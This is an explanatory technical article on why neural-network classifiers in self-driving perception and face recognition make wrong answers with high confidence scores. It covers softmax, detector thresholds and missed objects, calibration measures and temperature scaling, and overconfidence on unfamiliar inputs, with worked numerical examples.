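# High-confidence misclassification in autonomous driving and biometric identification: why it is a safety concern

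## Confidence scores, confident errors and the safety argument

High-confidence misclassification occurs when a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer with a confidence score so high that the rest of the system acts on the answer without checking it. It matters most when the action is hard to reverse. Automated vehicles use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers fitted to example data, to find pedestrians, vehicles and road signs in camera images. Police forces and border agencies use similar networks to judge whether two photographs show the same face. Engineers in both fields would like a low score to serve as a warning that slows the car or sends the photographs to a human examiner, but a confident error has a high score and so triggers neither response.

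### How a classifier produces a score

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. The image enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Successive layers multiply, add and reshape these numbers until one number, called a logit, remains for each label. Logits have no natural scale and may be negative, and only the differences between them affect the next step.

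A formula called softmax then converts the logits into positive values that add up to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The confidence score is usually the largest of these values. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) compares methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs and includes this score as a baseline because its simplicity makes it common in deployed systems.

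Suppose a classifier with the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, so the classifier outputs "car" with a score of 0.976. This calculation uses only the three logits, so if the camera faced a pedestrian and the earlier layers still produced 6, 2 and 1, the output would again be "car" at 0.976.

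The formula also has no option for "none of these", so if a horse walks into view, the three values must still add up to one. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give this as the reason softmax values are not probabilities of being right. They explain that softmax assumes a closed world with a fixed set of classes, while objects outside that set can appear on a road. For example, many data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

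Exponentials magnify small differences between logits. Raising the top logit from 6 to 7 lifts the score from 0.976 to 0.991, while halving all three logits lowers it to 0.82 without changing their order. The usual training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct class. This penalty falls from 0.024 at a score of 0.976 to 0.009 at 0.991, so training on labelled examples keeps rewarding scores closer to one. The penalty has no term that favours low scores on images unlike the examples.

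Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the confidence scores that neural networks gave their wrong answers. The mean was 86% for a classifier of handwritten digits, 80% for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and 66% for one with a hundred classes. Random noise fed to the digit classifier scored 91% on average. These networks were small by present standards, but later work on driving data found similar behaviour. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, plotted scores for pedestrians, cars and cyclists from two collections of road recordings. The scores clustered near zero and one, and misclassified objects also received high scores.

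### Object detectors and missed objects

A car needs to know what things are and where they are, so it uses an object detector, which draws boxes on the image and labels each one. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has a confidence value, which is trained to approximate the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The detector multiplies this value by a class probability to get the final score. For example, a box with a confidence value of 0.72 and a probability of 0.95 for "traffic cone" gets a final score of 0.68.

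The system then discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.75 for barriers and 0.7 for traffic cones and vertical panels, so a cone with a score of 0.68 is left out of the output. The threshold is deliberately high to reduce false detections, which could make a car brake unnecessarily, but it also makes the detector miss more real objects.

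A confidence threshold of 0.8 can let through more wrong predictions than right ones for a particular class. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that most "pedestrian" predictions with a score above 0.8 were mistakes. The model used point clouds, which are sets of distance measurements from a laser scanner in which a pole or a sign can resemble a standing person. It was labelling data for further training, so the result does not give an error rate for any car on the road.

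A detector reports no score for an object it misses. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses back through two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both consider many candidate boxes and score each one for every object class and for an extra class, "background". On a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. In about 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, at least one candidate box was in the right place, but the classification step gave no such box a score above the threshold for any object class. An earlier stage of Faster R-CNN had even marked these regions as likely to contain something.

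A miss is therefore an implicit answer of "background", and the system treats that answer as certain even if the network's internal scores indicated doubt. With a detection threshold of 0.3, a pedestrian whose best box scores 0.29 and a patch of bare asphalt whose best box scores 0.001 leave the same empty space in the output, and the path-planning software receives nothing that distinguishes them. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that ordinary detectors attach no uncertainty to the area outside their boxes, so "no object" comes to mean "safe to drive".

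Lowering the threshold recovers some of these objects but also produces more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. New thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the 20% limit, but the detector raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for.

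False detections are also easier to notice than missed objects. A false detection can cause phantom braking, a sudden stop for an object that does not exist, and *Failing to Learn* (2017) observes that test drivers flag such errors easily because the car stops or swerves. A missed object, as Taylor and colleagues put it, "leaves no trace at run time". To address this, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) added a second network solely to raise an alarm when a detector had overlooked a traffic sign.

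### Face recognition compares two images

A face recogniser usually works by comparing faces, not by choosing from a fixed list as an object classifier does. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes three steps: software finds a face in the image, converts it into a mathematical representation, and compares this with one or more stored representations. Each representation is a list of numbers, or vector, which engineers call a template or an embedding. Training places vectors from photographs of the same person close together and those from photographs of different people far apart, so the system can compare people who never appeared in its training data.

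The comparison produces one number. In *FaceNet* (2015), an early and influential system, the number is a squared distance, and a pair counts as the same person if the distance is at or below a threshold. *UniTSFace* (2023) uses a similarity score with a threshold between -1 and 1. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) notes that many products rescale the number. A rescaled score can look like a percentage.

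A similarity score measures how close two vectors are, so a score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance that two photographs show the same person. Softmax values must sum to one, so a high value for "car" forces the others down. Similarity scores have no such constraint, and five different people in a database can all score 0.6 against the same photograph. Testers have to measure how often strangers score above a given threshold.

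Face verification compares a person with one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. Face identification compares a photograph, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled images. NPL (2025), a report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory on a police search system, describes two settings for such a search: the number of top matches to return, and the threshold a gallery image must reach to enter the candidate list. If the person is not in the gallery, no image should reach the threshold, but without a threshold, a search for the ten best matches would still return ten faces.

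### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a wrong output that scores above the threshold at which the system acts without further checks, so whether an error counts as confident depends on the system as well as the network. If the network wrongly labels an object "car" with a score of 0.976, that is a confident error in a vehicle that accepts any score above 0.9, but not in one that requires 0.99 and otherwise slows down. In a face search, a stranger's photograph that scores above the match threshold is a confident error only if nobody examines the candidate before acting on it. A missed object fits the definition less well because it has no reported score, but it is included here because the system treats the space as empty without a check.

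Low accuracy is a separate fault from confident error, and a less accurate classifier can make fewer confident errors. Suppose two classifiers each process 1,000 images. The first makes 10 mistakes, all with scores above the threshold. The second makes 100 mistakes, but 98 of them score below the threshold and go to a fallback, which leaves 2 confident errors. Those 98 are uncertain errors, meaning that the answer is wrong but the low score gives the system a reason to hold back. Uncertain errors also cause problems, because they can make a car slow down repeatedly or leave an examiner with too many cases.

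Poor calibration is also distinct from confident error. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right over many cases, so that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. The remaining 1% are still confident errors. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, but a car or an examiner uses them one at a time.

### Unreliable confidence among other perception faults

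Engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, have included this problem in a wider list of "safety concerns" about neural networks in vehicle perception. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) named nine in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* and matched each with possible remedies. Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen. The table shows how the two lists correspond and which of the original concerns have reliable confidence information among their remedies in the 2020 paper.

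| Willers and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues | Reliable confidence among the remedies? |
|---|---|---|
| Development data differ from the real world | Limits on specifying the operating conditions; insufficient coverage of them; data biases; domain mismatch | Yes |
| Distributional shift over time | Unchanged | Yes |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Unchanged | No |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unchanged | Yes |
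| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Yes |
| Brittleness (small input changes alter the output) | Unchanged | Yes |
| Poor separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | No |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | No |
| Metrics that neglect safety | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | No |
| (none) | Side effects of model-building choices; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | (new in 2024) |

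Most entries describe why a network gives wrong answers or why its developers fail to find them in testing. Unreliable confidence instead removes a way to notice wrong answers while the car is driving. This matters because reliable confidence is a proposed remedy for four other concerns on the list, as the last column shows. If a network signalled low confidence about an unfamiliar vehicle, the car could rely more on another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver. Willers and colleagues name these three responses, which all depend on a trustworthy confidence signal.

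The Bosch lists also distinguish a network's error from the harm it may cause. They follow ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in vehicles even when no component has broken. Under this standard, a weakness in the network has no effect until some condition triggers it. The network then gives a wrong output, which may or may not make the vehicle behave dangerously. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop.

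### The argument in four premises

The case for treating confident errors as a safety problem in their own right has four premises:

1. Neural networks give some of their wrong answers high scores.
2. A planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed, or a person acts on such an answer as if it were settled.
3. The usual safeguards respond to low scores, so they do not respond to these errors.
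4. Harm follows before anything corrects the error.

All four conditions must hold in the same incident for harm to occur. A network can make thousands of confident errors without hurting anyone if the system around it prevents at least one of these conditions each time, so laboratory measurements of overconfidence alone cannot settle whether it is a safety concern.

Premise 1 is only that high-confidence errors exist, and the measurements above support it. It is harder to establish how common these errors are at the thresholds real systems use. If almost every wrong answer in field data scored below the operating threshold, the premise would be true but unimportant. A mean score of 86% on wrong answers does not settle this, because a system's threshold might be 99%.

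System design and human habit determine what happens after the network gives its answer. Melotti and colleagues write that in most cases decisions take into account only the network's prediction value. That is a general remark about the field, and manufacturers' designs may differ. Evidence against premise 2 would include driving planners that keep several interpretations of a scene open and choose actions that are safe under each, and records of police investigators who treated a face match as a lead and looked for separate evidence before making an arrest.

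Premise 3 could fail in two ways. First, scores may separate right from wrong answers better than the premise suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time for their digit classifier and 87% of the time for the hundred-class network. A well-placed threshold would then catch many errors, though it would also reject some correct answers. Second, a system may have safeguards that don't use the score. For example, a radar can report an obstacle that the camera network missed, however confident the network was. Such safeguards would count against the premise only if they worked when the network was confidently wrong.

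Premise 4 depends on whether an error is corrected in time. A camera takes many pictures a second, and Willers and colleagues note that a miss in a single frame may do no harm, since tracking software can be designed on the assumption that a pedestrian will not vanish within milliseconds. At 45 frames a second, the speed Redmon and colleagues reported for their detector, a car at 50 km/h moves about 31 centimetres between frames. If the same error persists for a full second, the car covers nearly 14 metres. An error also matters less when the pedestrian is far away. A car at 30 km/h takes a minute to reach a pedestrian 500 metres ahead, which gives the detector hundreds of further chances. Crash records would weaken the premise if they showed that confident errors usually last a few frames and end before the car has to react. A face search often starts from a single photograph, so there is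 no next frame to correct an error. In that case a person, such as an officer who checks an alibi, has to correct it before the arrest.

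## Calibration, and why a calibrated classifier still makes confident errors

Engineers can correct overconfident scores by adjusting them until they match how often the classifier is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if it meets this condition:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

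Here Ŷ is the classifier's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the confidence score.

### Expected calibration error

Testers cannot check this condition directly, because scores vary continuously and few answers in a test set share exactly the same one. Instead they sort the answers into bins of similar scores and compare the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

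$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. The table below shows the calculation for an invented classifier and 1,000 images.

| Score range | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
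| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to 0.046, so the ECE is 4.6%. The classifier is overconfident because its accuracy is below its mean confidence in every bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between accuracy and mean confidence in any bin, here 0.08.

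Neither measure counts confident errors. The top bin has the smallest gap in the table, but 30 of its 600 answers are wrong. Even if that bin were perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 0.98, it would still have 12 wrong answers. An ECE of zero also does not guarantee useful scores. This classifier is right 854 times out of 1,000. If it gave every answer a score of 0.854, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones.

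The measured calibration error also depends on the bins. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that grouping answers into bins can hide gaps between confidence and accuracy, while bins with few answers exaggerate them by chance. In one family of networks, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

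### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer version of ResNet, a 2016 design. Both sorted small photographs into a hundred classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the networks they tested on images and text had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

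Researchers traced this overconfidence to training. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, higher confidence scores still reduce the training penalty. Larger networks can fit the training examples more closely and so push their scores higher. In one training run, the penalty on new images got worse even as the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%, because the network's probabilities had become less reliable.

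Calibration was also worse in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, and in those trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features caused the overconfidence. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) cite theoretical work on simpler models whose calibration does not worsen steadily as the number of parameters grows.

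The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature T above one lowers the top score, and a temperature below one raises it. Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. Adjusting T alone cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method with thousands of parameters raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small calibration set.

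Temperature scaling can also go wrong if the calibration set contains no mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then effectively zero, which pushes every score towards one. A small set may contain no mistakes by luck, and scaling then makes the classifier more overconfident. As one safeguard, they suggest forbidding temperatures below one.

### Why rescaling cannot pick out the errors

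Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes the order of the labels for one image, so at a temperature of 2 the score for "car" in the earlier example falls to about 0.82, but "car" is still the answer. Rescaling also barely changes the order of different images, as these four "car" answers show:

| Logits (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.991 | 0.883 |
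| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.821 |
| 6, 2.4, −4 | 0.973 | 0.853 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.736 |

Only the two middle answers swap places, and their scores were already nearly equal. With two classes, no swap is possible because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits.

If an image of a car and an image of a pedestrian both produce the logits 6, 2 and 1, temperature scaling gives them the same confidence at any temperature. With a threshold of 0.95, the system accepts the top three answers in the table before rescaling and none afterwards. If the engineers then lower the threshold to 0.8 so that the self-driving car can operate normally, the system accepts the same three answers again, including the one that misclassifies the pedestrian.

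Detectors show the same pattern. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports a case in which recalibration cut a detector's calibration error from 0.153 to 0.022 but left the area under its precision-recall curve at 0.920. That area measures how well the scores rank correct detections above false ones.

### Newer networks

Newer image classifiers are less often overconfident. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutional layers of older image networks, were among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Using up to 300 times more images in the first stage of training improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

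Some later networks are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their scores imply. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ImageNet for three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% but an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%. The designs ranked differently on medical images, so good calibration on ImageNet may not carry over to road scenes either.

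At a fixed threshold, an underconfident network sends more answers to the fallback than a calibrated one. Correcting the underconfidence requires a temperature below one, which raises the score of every answer, including the wrong ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits 6, 2 and 1 give "car" a score of 0.9996. Recalibrating an underconfident network can therefore increase the number of confident errors unless the engineers also raise the threshold.

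### Calibration describes groups of answers

Calibration is defined over all answers with the same score, whatever the images show. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.999 to its answers for a million images, about 1,000 of those answers will be wrong, and calibration does not determine which ones.

A classifier can be calibrated overall and still make most of its confident errors in one kind of scene. Suppose it labels a million images, each with a score of 0.999, and 10,000 of them show people pushing bicycles at night. If it gets 900 of those wrong and only 100 of the other 990,000, its overall accuracy is 99.9%, which matches the score, but its accuracy for people pushing bicycles at night is only 91%. A face recognition system that converts its similarity scores into calibrated probabilities could have the same problem if most of its false matches involved one group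 of people.

Errors can also cluster in time, which does not change the ECE. A camera that takes 45 pictures a second produces a million in about six hours. If the 1,000 wrong answers were scattered across those hours, each would last a fraction of a second and tracking software might correct it. If they came one after another, the system would misclassify the scene for 22 seconds.

Developers can check calibration separately for groups they have thought of, such as night scenes or older people, but this takes a lot of labelled data. If the true error rate in a group is one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 images from that group contains one error on average and no errors 37% of the time. If the error rate is three times as high, the sample still contains no errors about 5% of the time.

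### How much error remains above the threshold

Calibration error does not show how many confident errors a system will make, so some researchers measure those errors directly. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues classified each answer as right or wrong, and as certain or uncertain according to a threshold. Their "remaining error rate" is the share of all images for which the network was certain but wrong, and their "remaining accuracy rate" is the share for which it was certain and right. A network that was never certain would have a remaining error rate of zero, but it would keep the vehicle permanently in its fallback mode.

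They used three collections of images: handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes and German traffic signs in 43 classes. They compared five ways to produce a confidence score:

- the ordinary softmax value
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs with random parts of the network switched off
- an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks
- learned confidence, an extra output trained to predict whether the answer is right
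- evidential deep learning, which estimates how much evidence supports each label

On the small photographs, reducing the remaining error from almost 12% to 2% required lowering the remaining accuracy to 75%. Of every 100 images, 23 would then go to the fallback, including about 13 that the network had classified correctly, and 2 of the 77 accepted answers would still be wrong. On the digits, the remaining error fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of accuracy, but so few errors were left that chance may explain some of the differences between methods.

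The ensemble gave the best results on all three collections. Softmax did better than expected on the traffic signs, but the other methods tested there could reduce the remaining error. The softmax results came from a six-layer network. A larger network's softmax scores on the small photographs were worse calibrated and less useful for rejecting errors.

Learned confidence shows that a classifier can make relatively few confident errors without being well calibrated. Its scores were poorly calibrated because it often gave correct answers low confidence. It still came second on the small photographs when judged by remaining error and accuracy, because it gave even lower confidence to many of the wrong answers. These tests used small, cropped images, so the percentages do not predict error rates on a road.

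### Calibrating an object detector

A detector can label an object correctly but draw its box in the wrong place. The usual calibration measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), compares confidence with precision, the share of reported boxes that match real objects. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) criticised calibration measures that do not cover both the label and the position of the box.

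*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) describes a location-aware version, LaECE, that addresses this by multiplying precision by the average overlap between correct detections and the true boxes. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 90 match real objects with an average overlap of 0.8. Its D-ECE is zero because 90% of the boxes are correct, but its LaECE is 0.18, the difference between the score of 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

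The confidence threshold also matters, because the rest of the vehicle receives only the boxes that pass it. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues challenged the common practice of combining D-ECE with average precision, which measures accuracy across many thresholds. According to Taylor and colleagues, Kuzucu's team showed that this practice measures calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes, and instead measured both on the boxes a deployed system would keep.

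*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that under this stricter test, isotonic regression, a simple correction that replaces old scores with new ones using a rising step function, beat the specially trained detector Cal-DETR by more than 7 points of D-ECE on a standard collection of photographs. Because the function never falls, it can give two boxes the same score but cannot move a correct box above a false one that previously outscored it.

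Missed objects remain a problem even if the scores of the reported boxes are well calibrated. Taylor and colleagues cite a result from Oksuz and colleagues, who tested a detector on a different driving dataset from the one it was trained on. At its operating threshold, 13.2% of the boxes it reported were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects.

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that, after the final processing steps of Faster R-CNN, the probabilities for "background" were too high and those for real objects too low. Background is the class a detector implicitly assigns to everything it does not report. The usual calibration measures exclude background predictions, so they do not detect this error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* proposes measuring calibration for each real object in the image instead of each reported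 box.

### When human labels disagree

Calibration also depends on the labels used to decide whether an answer is right. When several people label an image and disagree, developers usually keep only the majority answer. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how this can make a classifier seem better calibrated than it is. If seven out of ten people call a blurred shape a pedestrian, the majority label treats "pedestrian" as certain, and temperature scaling then favours a score near one over 0.7.

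They demonstrated the effect on artificial data with three groups of points, one of which had labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but increased it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn in proportion to the actual split.

They then used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an error of 4.3% against the full range of human answers. Fitting it to all the answers gave a temperature of 3.18 and an error of 1.5%. Using one randomly chosen human label per image worked almost as well, so developers may not need to pay for dozens of labels per image.

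Their tests covered everyday photographs, text and skin conditions, but no road scenes. Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide on the road. A distant figure either is or is not a pedestrian, and a split vote reflects only how little people can tell from the image. A score of 0.7 would at least pass that doubt on to the planner. But if all ten people mistake a pedestrian for a signpost, calibrating to their answers still favours a high score for "signpost".

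### What better calibration can solve

It might seem that confident errors would disappear if every score matched the true chance of being right. Better calibration does solve a real problem on familiar data, because it lets engineers choose thresholds according to the cost of each kind of error. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule based on λ, the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, discarding it has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The detector should therefore keep the box when

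$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A designer who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should set the threshold at 0.1. This only works if about one in ten boxes scored 0.1 contains an object.

Calibrated scores also let a system combine sensors correctly. Suppose the prior probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.5, and that a camera gives a probability of 0.9 and a radar gives 0.8. If the two sensors make their errors independently, their odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 36 to 1, a combined probability of 0.97. But if the camera is right only 60% of the time when its score is 0.9, the correct combined probability is 0.86.

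Calibration also lets engineers estimate how many errors to expect above a threshold. In the first table, the top bin's mean confidence of 0.98 implies 12 errors in 600 answers, but there were 30. After recalibration, the scores in that bin would average 0.95, and an engineer could decide that the risk was too high. However, raising the threshold on the original scores would reject almost the same answers, because recalibration hardly changes their order. Recalibration helps engineers choose the threshold but gives them no new way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

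A classifier can reduce confident errors without rejecting more correct answers only by making fewer mistakes or by giving its mistakes lower scores relative to its correct answers. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better-calibrated one on a task where each could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty even when up to 70% of the cases went unanswered, and other pairs of networks gave the same result.

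All these benefits depend on the calibration images resembling those the system processes in use, an assumption Guo and colleagues made. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could make the scores less reliable on severely corrupted images.

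## Unfamiliar, degraded and deliberately altered inputs

Engineers calibrate a classifier on images they have collected, but the images it processes in use may differ in three ways. Unfamiliar inputs show something that the training data did not contain, such as a mattress on a motorway. Degraded inputs show familiar things poorly because of fog, glare, blur or low resolution. Deliberately altered inputs contain a change designed to cause a wrong answer. All three can produce confident errors, but a remedy for one may not work for another because their causes differ.

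### Unfamiliar objects and closed sets of classes

A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot correctly label an object outside that list. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of networks that label every pixel of an image, distinguishes an unusual member of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, from an object whose category was missing from the training data. A network can still label the odd vehicle correctly, but better accuracy on the known classes cannot help it label lost cargo or a wild animal. The only useful output for those objects is a low confidence score. According to the survey, networks often give them a wrong label with high confidence.

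The consequences depend on which wrong label the network assigns. A car would probably brake for a deer labelled "pedestrian" but not for one labelled "road" or, in an object detector, "background".

Some designs depend on unfamiliar objects receiving low confidence scores. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that treats detections above a confidence threshold as reliable and screens only those below it for unknown objects. An unfamiliar object with a high score would skip this screening.

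### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks gives scores close to one to inputs that are far enough from anything in training. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common processing step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The proof has four steps:

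1. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches between these two states, the whole network only multiplies the pixel values by fixed numbers and adds constants. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. Take an image x, written as a list of pixel values, and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. The growing input therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later. Because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and stays there.
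3. In that last region, the logit of class k is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

   where the vector v_k and the number a_k are constants for that region. The lead of the top class over any other class therefore grows in proportion to α.

4. Softmax depends only on these leads. If k is the top class, its softmax value is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\left[\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_l\right]}}$$

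   As α grows, every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so p_k tends to one.

For example, if the constants a_k are zero, doubling the input changes the logits from 6, 2 and 1 to 12, 4 and 2. This raises the top softmax value from 0.976 to 0.9996, although the doubled image contains no new evidence about the object.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. At a temperature of 2, the doubled input scores 0.976 again, but doubling it once more brings the score back to 0.9996. Hein and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, rejecting low-scoring answers will not catch these inputs.

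The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k in a region, because their logits would then differ by a fixed amount there. It holds for almost every direction, except those in which the logits of two classes tie exactly for the fastest growth. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not those with other components, such as the attention layers of Vision Transformers.

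Radial basis function networks, an older design, do not behave this way. Their outputs depend on the distance between the input and stored training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that, for inputs far from those examples, the networks' scores become nearly equal for all classes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence mainly to ordinary training, which chooses one set of network parameters without accounting for uncertainty about whether that set is right.

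The main objection to applying the theorem to cars and face recognition is that α must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a camera image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test the effect in practice, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing amounts until their networks gave a score of 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but when they forced the pixel values back into the normal range, more than 98% of the inputs still scored above 95%.

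### Scores on realistic unfamiliar images

Measurements on real photographs matter more here than the theorem, because road scenes and faces do not look like amplified noise. Hein and colleagues tested their ten-class network on images from several other collections. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar test images and counted how many of the other images passed it.

| Images shown to the network | Mean confidence score | Share above the threshold |
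|---|---|---|
| Familiar test images | 0.949 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78% |
| Small photographs from a hundred other classes | 0.764 | 72% |
| Other everyday photographs | 0.757 | 70% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 67% |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 82% |

The network had no correct label for any of the unfamiliar images, yet at least two-thirds of each kind passed the threshold. Their mean scores were lower than those of familiar images, however, and a randomly chosen familiar image scored higher than a randomly chosen classroom image 87% of the time.

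Other researchers consider this fall in the scores more important. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that familiar images score higher than unfamiliar ones between 75% and 99% of the time in common tests. Methods designed to express uncertainty typically improve this figure by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the later layers of a network, which respond to features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of these features, or contains them in unusual combinations, so it produces smaller numbers in the final layer. These smaller numbers lower the score, as a higher temperature would.

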